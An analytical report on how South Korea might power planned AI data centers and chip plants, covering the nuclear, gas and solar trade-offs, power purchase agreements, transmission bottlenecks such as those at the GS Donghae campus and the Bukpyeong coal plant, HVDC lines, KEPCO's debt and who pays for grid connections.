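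Advocates of nuclear power argue that renewables alone cannot meet the growth in demand. Shim Hyungjin of Seoul National University, a vice president of the Korean Nuclear Society, has proposed opening two large reactors and one SMR every year from 2039 to 2050, for a total of 24 large reactors and 12 SMRs. The proposal assumes that renewables will meet 30% of demand in 2050. According to the Asia Business Daily, the large reactors would require at least three additional sites. Shim made the proposal in April, when the forecast for 2040 was much lower. The higher August forecast strengthens the argument that the country needs more carbon-free power, but it does not make reactors faster to build.

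The climate group Solutions for Our Climate is more concerned about building too many power plants. It estimates that the new gas plants in the previous plan would run at only 11% of capacity by 2038, or two to three hours a day, according to Bizhankook. Even when plants are idle, KEPCO has to make capacity payments to their owners for being available, and customers ultimately bear the cost.

Electricity from a gas plant is very expensive when the plant runs rarely. If a plant cost 1.3 trillion won per gigawatt, repaying that over 20 years at 7% interest would take about 120 billion won per gigawatt each year. Before fuel, that is around 127 won per kilowatt-hour if the plant generates 11% of its maximum annual output, compared with 23 won at 60%.

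A plant that runs for two hours a day may still be justified, since backup plants are useful on the worst days. The critics' case depends on whether something cheaper could do the same job. Batteries or lower use by large customers often could for a few hours, but not for a windless, cloudy week in January, so some rarely used gas plants are probably worth having.

The 11% estimate also predates the mega-projects. If the chip plants and data centers are built as forecast, the gas plants will run much more and release more carbon dioxide. If they aren't, use of the gas plants could fall to 11% or lower, and adding more of them for the mega-projects would lower it further. The planners could limit both risks by approving gas plants in stages, as construction starts on the chip plants and data centers.

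The other dispute is about surplus electricity. On mild, sunny days in spring and autumn, people use little heating or cooling while solar output is high. Reactors normally run at constant power, and if supply exceeds demand, the grid's frequency rises and equipment can disconnect automatically. Grid operators already order some solar farms in the southwest to shut down at such times, which is known as curtailment. Sung Won-ki, a professor emeritus at Kangwon National University, told Bizhankook that more reactors would worsen the clash between nuclear and solar power, and called for more storage instead.

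The planned amount of solar power would cause surpluses with or without new reactors. In the August forecast, electricity use averages 97 GW in 2040. At noon on a clear April day, 155 GW of panels could produce about 108 GW. Even at average demand, solar alone would leave a surplus of 11 GW, and another 35 GW from reactors would raise it to 46 GW. The country would need storage in either case, but much more of it to keep all the reactors at full power.

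Nuclear engineers answer that reactors can reduce their output. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power is developing a way to run its large reactors at 50% of full output, and the i-SMR is meant to go as low as 20%, up to 300 times a year. In the April example, halving the output of all the reactors would remove about 17 GW of the surplus. But Kim Hangon, the head of the i-SMR project, admits that Korea has no experience running reactors this way. It also costs money, because running a reactor at half power saves only a little fuel and doesn't reduce its loan payments.

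The two camps are partly arguing about different times of day and year. Solar power with batteries is the faster and probably cheaper way to meet demand on summer afternoons and ordinary nights. Reactors are most valuable during long periods with little sun, but building them for those weeks alone would be as wasteful as the idle gas plants. Data centers somewhat strengthen the case for reactors because they use power around the clock, including on spring afternoons when other demand is low.

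### What the data centers would emit

When a new data center switches on, the extra electricity comes mainly from gas and coal plants, except in hours when the grid would otherwise curtail solar power. Outside those hours, solar and wind farms already sell all the electricity the weather allows. Reactors usually run at full power too.

Gas plants release about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, and coal plants release about twice as much. If the first phase ran entirely on extra gas power, it would add about 22 million tonnes a year, around 3% of South Korea's emissions of roughly 700 million tonnes. If it ran on coal, it would add between 6% and 7%. The country is already cutting emissions too slowly to meet its climate target, as 이 (2026) notes in *온실가스 감축은 더딘데 AI 전력은 급증*.

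New renewables lower these figures only if they come on top of what developers would have built anyway. A company that buys the output of an existing solar farm can call its data center green, but other customers use more gas power as a result, and total emissions stay the same. Gas plants also last longer than the shortage they are meant to fix. Ha Ji-hyun, a lawyer at Solutions for Our Climate, warned at the September forum that gas plants built to replace coal might have to close early because the country aims for net-zero emissions by 2050. A plant that opens in 2035 would be only 15 years old by then.

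### How a data center can buy power

Most data centers buy from KEPCO. They pay a fixed charge based on the most power they may draw and a price per kilowatt-hour that varies with the season and time of day. KEPCO combines output from all kinds of plants, so customers get a continuous supply without having to arrange backup. The builders are still waiting for details of the special tariff the government promised in June.

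A power purchase agreement (PPA) lets a user buy electricity from a particular generator under a long-term contract. South Korea introduced these agreements in 2021, and *A Study on a Korea-Specific Nuclear PPA Model* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. In a direct PPA, the generator supplies the user, and several generators and users can take part. In a third-party PPA, KEPCO acts as the intermediary between the generator and a single user. The user must have a demand of more than 300 kilowatts, which any AI data center exceeds, and a generator that sends its power over the grid must generally have a capacity of more than one megawatt.

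Only six sources qualify: solar, wind, hydro, marine, geothermal and bioenergy. The buyer must take everything the generator supplies in each hour, which limits how much solar power a data center can sensibly buy. A site with a steady draw of 0.75 GW could use all the power from 0.75 GW of panels, but they would cover about 15% of its yearly needs. With more panels, it would have to store the midday surplus or pay for power it couldn't use. A 0.75 GW offshore wind farm would cover about 35%. In both cases, KEPCO would supply the rest.

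American tenants may insist on such contracts anyway. Many large technology companies have promised to run on renewable or carbon-free power, so a wind contract can help a data center owner attract them. Long contracts also help wind developers borrow money, so data center owners could speed up the construction of renewables by signing early.

Lee and colleagues at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute want to let nuclear reactors sell electricity through power purchase agreements. Microsoft, Amazon and other American companies already have nuclear contracts, including one to restart a closed reactor at Three Mile Island. In Korea, the state-owned operator has signed memoranda with the equipment maker LS Electric and the city of Daegu on direct supply from small modular reactors. SK wants to build in Daegu, among other places, so direct supply from these reactors could eventually matter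 to the second phase.

The objection is that it would be unfair for data centers to sign contracts for electricity from Korea's existing reactors. That electricity is cheap and helps keep everyone's bills down, and without it other customers would be left with more expensive gas power. Lee and colleagues accept the point and suggest returning part of the price difference to the public, for example through payments for grid improvements. A simpler safeguard would be to allow contracts only for new reactors, although none could supply electricity in time for the first phase.

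A company may also generate power for its own use. Kim Eun-seong of Next told Bizhankook that the government should encourage the largest users to build their own plants and grid connections, as in the United States, and help them with faster permits. If the expected demand never came, the companies would bear the loss, most of which falls on the public under the present system.

Gas would be the realistic choice for powering a gigawatt site before 2030. The site's owner would have to own the plant, since the AI data center act bars it from buying power directly from someone else's gas plant next door. A landlord such as GS would also have to establish whether power for a tenant's servers counts as its own use. A site with its own plant still needs a spare turbine or a KEPCO connection for repairs and breakdowns, so self-supply would reduce but not end its dependence on the grid.

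## Power lines, site locations and the finances of the state utility

Most of South Korea's large power plants stand on the coasts, but about two-fifths of its electricity goes to the region around Seoul. KEPCO, which owns the grid, has too few lines between the coasts and that region. Some plants therefore run far below capacity while developers near Seoul cannot get a connection. A new long-distance line takes about a decade to build, so a data center due by 2029 needs a site where the grid already has spare capacity.

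### Surplus on the coasts, shortage around Seoul

Seoul generated about 7% of the electricity it used in 2025. Gangwon, on the east coast, and South Chungcheong, on the west coast, each generated more than 150% of what it used, according to Samil PwC's *에너지고속도로와 전력망대전환* (2026). The capital region (Seoul, Incheon and Gyeonggi) bought 222.8 TWh, or 40.6% of the electricity sold in the country.

Analysts at S&P Global Energy expect the capital region to keep generating only about half of the electricity it needs until 2050, as Won (2026) reports in *Regional dynamics drive South Korea's power market shift*. At 2025 electricity sales, the region has to bring in roughly 110 TWh a year, an average of almost 13 GW. The analysts expect Honam, the southwestern region around Gwangju, to generate 223% of its needs by 2050.

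South Korea's transmission network grew by only 26% while peak demand doubled from 47 to 94 GW and generating capacity grew by 154%, according to Samil PwC. Na Kyung-won, a People Power Party lawmaker, calculated that the seven main lines into the capital region were congested for more than half of both 2024 (5,751 hours) and 2025 (4,864 hours), according to 신 (2026), in *수도권 '전기길' 1년 중 60% 꽉 막혔다···AI 전력수요에 '송전망 대란' 우려*.

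When a line into the capital region is full, the grid operator has to reduce output from plants at the far end and run others on the Seoul side, often more expensive gas plants. A new data center in Seoul adds to this problem, while one near the plants at the far end eases it because its electricity doesn't have to cross the full line.

Data center companies have mostly chosen the capital region, where their customers and the best network connections are. The region has 79% of the country's commercial data centers with at least 500 square meters of floor space. Jang Hye-deok, who heads the data center company Equinix in Korea, told a seminar in September that a site with plenty of power and cooling still cannot serve as a hub without good network links (황, 2026, *AI 데이터센터 전력망 증설비, 국민에 전가해선 안 돼*). Her point applies more to inference for Korean users than to training, which can run far from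 customers.

### Who gets a connection

The government is using the power system impact assessment to push data centers out of the capital region. Samil PwC lists 24 projects in Incheon that went through this assessment between June 2024 and September 2025, and all of them failed. Nineteen were data centers, for which applicants had requested a total of 950 MW.

In November 2026 the climate ministry raised the test's pass mark for data centers in the capital region from 70 points to 75, including for developers still awaiting a result, according to 이 (2026) in *데이터센터 수도권 진입장벽 더 높인다*. The mark stays at 70 elsewhere, according to Edaily's *데이터센터 지방 분산 유도* (2026). The industry says it is unfair to set a stricter standard for one kind of business. But if every project in Incheon already failed at 70 points, the higher mark will change little there.

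The science ministry's draft rules of 20 November would exempt data centers of up to 50 MW outside the capital region from the assessment, Voltgrid News reported. The AI data center act had left this size limit open. The limit is too low to help the first phase, since even the first 100 MW at Donghae is twice as large. SK will need an assessment for each of its big campuses unless it can divide them into parts of 50 MW or less.

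In February the climate ministry said it would replace "first come, first served" in the grid connection queue with priority for projects the grid needs, and act against developers who hold a place without building, according to Shin & Kim's *기후에너지환경부 2026년 주요 업무계획 발표* (2026). Its example was village solar schemes, so the reform seems to be mainly for power plants. The ministry also plans to reuse the grid connections of coal plants that close, as Argus Media reported in *South Korea sets out 2026 energy transition plan* (2026). Most of those plants close in the 2030s, which makes the plan more useful for SK's second phase than for its first.

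### The coal plants beside Donghae

The east coast has about 18 GW of nuclear and coal plants, but its transmission lines can carry only 11 GW. When the lines are full, nuclear plants get priority, so the private coal plants there run at only 20% to 40% of capacity, Samil PwC found. Their owners still have to repay the construction costs. Unsettled payments of more than 1 trillion won made these plants the country's clearest example of stranded assets, meaning plants or lines that cannot earn back their cost.

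One of these plants is the 1.19 GW Bukpyeong coal plant in Donghae, which opened in March 2017. GS E&R, a GS Group company, owns 51% of it, and the state-owned generator Korea East-West Power owns 34%, according to Power Technology. w.media reported that GS plans to rely on its existing plant near the campus, and that this plant runs at about 30% of capacity because new transmission lines are late. The data center would give the plant a customer that it can supply without those lines, so GS could profit from both.

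How the electricity would get from the plant to the campus is less certain. *GS AI Infra*, an entry in Baxtel's data center directory, describes a direct supply from the Bukpyeong plant. But GS's underground cable will run to KEPCO's Bukpyeong substation, and Gangwon province has proposed supplying the campus in stages through the Bukpyeong and Donghae substations. A grid connection therefore looks more likely than a private line. The campus would then draw on whatever the east coast's plants were producing, and any contract with the coal plant would determine who pays whom.

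GS had not announced such a contract by the time it broke ground. In *'송전제약 PPA' 동해 GS AI데이터센터 전력 해법 될까*, 이 (2026) discusses a "transmission-constraint PPA" as a possible solution. It would let a plant whose output is limited by full transmission lines sell directly to a nearby user. Ordinary power purchase agreements cover only renewable sources, so GS would need this special arrangement to buy coal power without going through KEPCO. The plant's owner could profit from any price above its fuel and running costs for electricity it otherwise cannot sell, and the data center could save money at any price below KEPCO's tariff.

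The Bukpyeong plant is too small for the whole campus. At a load factor of 75%, the first 1.2 GW would draw 0.9 GW on average. Running at 85% of capacity, the plant would produce about 1 GW, just enough if all of it went to the campus and the plant never broke down. The full 2.4 GW would draw 1.8 GW on average and need other plants as well. The coast has enough spare capacity for that, since the power lines cannot carry about 7 GW out of the region when every plant is available.

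This advantage will not last. KEPCO is building two large lines from the east coast to the capital region, and once they open, the coal plants can sell to Seoul again and will have less reason to offer GS a discount. The government also wants to close all coal plants by 2040. Bukpyeong's 30-year design life runs until 2047, so it is probably among the plants due to close early, between 2037 and 2039. A campus that opens in 2028 could count on it for about ten years, unless officials kept it in the emergency reserve, where it could not supply a data center every day.

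Donghae is nevertheless the first-phase site best matched to its power supply. The first 100 MW would use about 1% of the capacity stuck on the east coast, so the 2028 opening depends more on the local substation and cable than on any new power plant or long-distance line.

### Solar power and chip plants in the southwest

The southwest also has electricity it cannot send out, but much of it is solar power generated around midday. Existing lines can carry only 4.5 GW from Honam to the capital region. According to Samil PwC, if KEPCO added no capacity, Honam's surplus renewable power would reach 58.5 GW in the late 2030s, thirteen times what the lines can carry.

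On a sunny day in the late 2030s, new customers in the region would use only about a tenth of that surplus. At a load factor of 80%, the four Gwangju fabs would draw 5 GW around the clock, and SK's gigawatt of data centers would add about 0.75 GW. Grid operators would still have to shut down solar farms or send the rest of the power elsewhere.

At night the region would be short of power, because the fabs cannot stop and, together with the data centers, would use more than its spare output. Storing enough midday solar power to run both for the other fifteen hours would take about 87 GWh of batteries. At the price given earlier, 0.3 trillion won per GWh, the batteries would cost 26 trillion won, and their charge would not last through a cloudy week. The alternative is to bring in power from other regions, using some of the same lines that carry solar power out by day.

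Moving industry to the southwest reduces how much power has to travel to Seoul and gives solar farms a large customer at midday. New lines are still needed, though supporters of the plan sometimes imply otherwise.

Lee Jongsoo, an energy economist at Seoul National University, argued at the August forum on the 12th Basic Plan that the state should secure power before deciding where industry goes (Asia Business Daily). GS did roughly that at Donghae, whereas the government chose the Gwangju site first and has been working out the electricity supply since.

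### The "energy highway" and the east-coast lines

The government's main solution is a network of high-voltage direct current (HVDC) lines along the coasts, which it calls an "energy highway". The ordinary grid uses alternating current (AC), which changes direction many times a second, so an HVDC line needs a converter station at each end, one to turn AC into direct current and one to turn it back.

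High-voltage direct current (HVDC) is much better suited to long undersea cables than alternating current (AC). An undersea AC cable uses part of its capacity to charge and discharge itself, which limits its length to about 50 to 100 km in practice. HVDC does not have this problem, and operators can set how much power it carries and in which direction. On an AC grid, power divides among the lines according to their impedance, so one line can be overloaded while another has room. HVDC's drawback is that its converter stations are expensive, and only a few companies in the world can supply them as complete systems.

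KEPCO's long-term plan, as Samil PwC summarizes it, gives these dates for the main lines:

| HVDC line | Region served | Length | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| East coast to Singapyeong | East coast to capital region | 230 km | October 2026 |
| East coast to Dongseoul | East coast to capital region | 280 km | December 2027 |
| Saemangeum to Seohwaseong | Southwest to capital region | 220 km | December 2031 |
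| Sinhaenam to Dangjin | Southwest to central region | 290 km | December 2036 |
| Sinhaenam to West Incheon | Southwest to capital region | 350 km | December 2038 |
| Saemangeum to Yeongheung | Southwest to capital region | 210 km | December 2038 |

Only the two east-coast lines are due before the first phase ends. The first west-coast line follows two years later. KEPCO intends to build the west-coast route in 2 GW blocks, so one block would raise the limit between Honam and the capital region from 4.5 to about 6.5 GW. The government wants to join the west, south and east coasts in a U-shaped network in the 2040s.

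Even these dates may be too early. Thirty of the 54 new lines and substations in the previous electricity plan are likely to be late, Asia Business Daily reported in August. The east-coast project is already 66 months behind schedule because KEPCO took longer than planned to settle the route and local authorities refused permits. The longest delay was on a 345-kilovolt line between North Dangjin and Sintangjeong, on the west side of the country, which KEPCO started in 2003, planned to finish in 2012 and finished in December 2024. A substation in Jangseong, which is next to Gwangju and closer to the future fabs, fell 77 months behind after its location changed and permits stalled.

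A 345-kilovolt line takes 9 to 13 years to build, compared with about 13 months for a solar farm. Disputes over sites, routes and permits were the main causes of delay in the five late projects that Samil PwC examines, and construction itself is rarely the problem. Residents worry about their health and property values, and they gain little from a line that carries power to a factory elsewhere.

The National Assembly passed a special law in February 2025 to speed up power line construction. The law set up a grid committee under the prime minister, gave local communities 60 days to respond and raised compensation for landowners. The government has since put 99 projects under the law, including 3,855 km of lines, and aims to cut the usual construction time from 13 years to 9. Even at that pace, a line that KEPCO started planning now would not open until about 2035. Won reports that S&P's analysts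 remain cautious about completion dates despite the law, given KEPCO's record.

Paying residents more would cost little compared with the delays. Germany pays up to €40,000 per kilometer of new line. At that rate, compensation for all 3,855 km would total about 270 billion won, while KEPCO needs around 70 trillion won for its grid program. But Samil PwC argues that the conflict is mostly about trust and that residents also want early information, a choice of routes and underground cables in sensitive places.

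The west-coast lines will end at places such as Incheon, where the local grid is already too full for new data centers. Without stronger substations and lines inside the capital region, an undersea cable costing trillions of won could deliver less power than it was designed to carry.

### KEPCO's debt and the electricity bill

Park Chan-guk of Hankuk University of Foreign Studies said at the September seminar that KEPCO owes more than 200 trillion won and needs about 70 trillion won more for lines and substations by 2038. The additional amount works out to nearly 6 trillion won a year. It probably excludes most of the extra lines for the mega-projects, because the 2038 date matches the previous electricity plan.

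The 70 trillion won for the lines is only about an eighth of the 550 trillion won planned for the first phase of data centers. Spread over all customers, it would not raise bills much either. If KEPCO borrowed the money at 4% and repaid it over 40 years, it would pay about 3.5 trillion won a year. Divided by 2025 sales of 549 TWh, that is 6.4 won per kilowatt-hour, less than 4% of the 170 won assumed earlier for a data center's electricity.

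The old debt makes it harder for KEPCO to borrow more. If three-quarters of it carried interest at 3%, KEPCO would pay 4.5 trillion won a year, or about 8 won per kilowatt-hour, before building anything. There are three main ways to pay for new lines:

- **Bonds:** KEPCO borrows now, and later customers repay the money with interest.
- **Tariffs:** All customers pay a little more per kilowatt-hour, including those who gain nothing from the new line.
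- **Connection charges:** The data center or factory that needs the line pays for it, usually before it opens.

Bonds are the easiest option politically because nobody's bill rises at first. But Han Ga-hee of Solutions for Our Climate warned that large KEPCO bond issues could absorb money that other companies want to borrow (Bizhankook). Those companies would include the data center builders, and investors generally lend to a state-backed utility first. SK Hyper alone hopes to raise hundreds of trillions of won in the same years.

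How much tariffs rise depends on whether the new fabs and data centers are built. If electricity use reached the August forecast of 847 TWh in 2040, the same 3.5 trillion won would cost only 4.2 won per kilowatt-hour, although KEPCO would also need more lines to deliver it. If the fabs and data centers were never built, existing customers would pay the full 6.4 won per kilowatt-hour for lines they did not need. Jang Ki-cheol, the science ministry official in charge of AI data center policy, acknowledged this risk at the seminar, saying that too many lines and substations would leave equipment idle.

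Connection charges protect other customers best, but a data center's contract can end before its connection is paid off. These contracts usually run for 10 to 20 years, Park said, while power plants and grids last 30 to 50. If KEPCO spent 1 trillion won connecting one campus and recovered it in equal payments over 40 years at 4% interest, it would still be owed 789 billion won if the user left after 15 years, because the early payments are mostly interest.

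Charging the full cost over 15 years instead would raise the yearly payment from 51 to 90 billion won. That is less than half a percent of the nearly 20 trillion won a year it costs to own and run a 1.2 GW data center. AI data center operators can easily afford their own connections on this faster schedule, so KEPCO has little reason to give them 40 years.

Park wants operators to pay for equipment that serves only their site. Shin Dong-hyun of the Korea Energy Economics Institute would go further and have the tariff rules require whoever makes a grid reinforcement necessary to pay a reasonable share of its cost. Yet Shin also proposes discounts on connection charges, free standby power and lower tariffs for data centers outside the capital region. These proposals are compatible only if the discounts are smaller than what KEPCO saves by not sending the power to Seoul. The special tariff the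 government promised in June should meet the same test, because otherwise households would subsidize computing for foreign AI companies.

### Regional prices

Letting electricity prices vary by region would reward good locations more systematically. South Korea now has a single national wholesale price, the price at which power plants sell. The government planned to introduce locational marginal pricing by the end of 2026. Such pricing lowers the price where full transmission lines keep surplus power from leaving and raises it where power is scarce, so electricity would be cheaper in Gangwon and Honam than around Seoul.

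Critics call the reform a stopgap, because power plants outside the capital region would earn less while the transmission lines that could solve their problem remain unfinished, 신 reports. Private coal plants on the east coast would be hurt most, and solar developers in Honam might build less. These are real drawbacks, but low prices would also attract customers to these regions, and a data center can be built years before a transmission line is finished.

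The reform would lower most data centers' bills only if KEPCO's retail tariff also varied by region, because data centers usually buy at that tariff. Until then, a lower wholesale price in Gangwon would help KEPCO but leave GS's bill unchanged. Even with a regional retail tariff, a 10% discount would save an AI data center only about 0.12 trillion won a year per gigawatt, less than 1% of its total costs.

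### Private lines or a public grid

Until 2026, only KEPCO could build transmission lines. On 20 August of that year, the National Assembly passed three laws that open this work to private companies, as 김 (2026) reports in *앞으로 민간기업도 송전망 건설한다…'3대 메가' 전력수요 대응*. The government hopes the laws will speed up construction of lines for the mega-projects.

Kim Eun-seong's proposal goes further. It would have the largest users build their own power plants as well as grid connections, and bear the loss if demand falls short. In the United States, President Donald Trump has pressed technology companies to build their own power plants, and SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, has proposed building data centers and power plants together, according to Financial News' *From Trump–Chey Tae-won 'data center + power plant' push to Korea's special act* (2026). Google has already committed to buying electricity from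 a restarted nuclear plant in Iowa for 25 years, according to the government's Smart City portal (2026). That is longer than most data center contracts in Korea.

Kim's argument is strongest for equipment with one user. If GS pays for the cable from the substation to its campus, it will think harder about how much capacity it needs, and nobody else loses money if the tenants don't come. Private money would also help where KEPCO's debt is holding up a project.

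But money has not been the main cause of delay. A private company would face the same residents and local authorities as KEPCO, and people may be even less willing to give up land for a company's profit than for the public grid. Private investors also expect a higher return than KEPCO pays on its bonds. If a private builder needed 7% instead of 4%, a 1 trillion won line would cost 75 billion won a year over 40 years instead of 51 billion, and electricity customers would probably pay the difference.

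Long-distance lines are also more useful when everyone shares them. A line from Honam to Seoul can carry solar power north at noon and other power south at night, and it can help either region when a large plant fails. If each fab or data center built a separate line for its own peak, the country would need more routes through more villages, and many of the lines would use only about half their capacity most of the time.

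It would be better for users to pay for their own connections and for KEPCO to own the long-distance grid, but before KEPCO reinforces the grid for a campus, the developer should commit to a minimum payment for about 15 years, whether or not it uses the power. GS could commit to this for its first 100 MW without much risk. It would want a tenant before committing for the full 2.4 GW, and so would SK at the sites it has yet to choose. KEPCO would therefore learn fairly quickly which of the planned gigawatts need a line.
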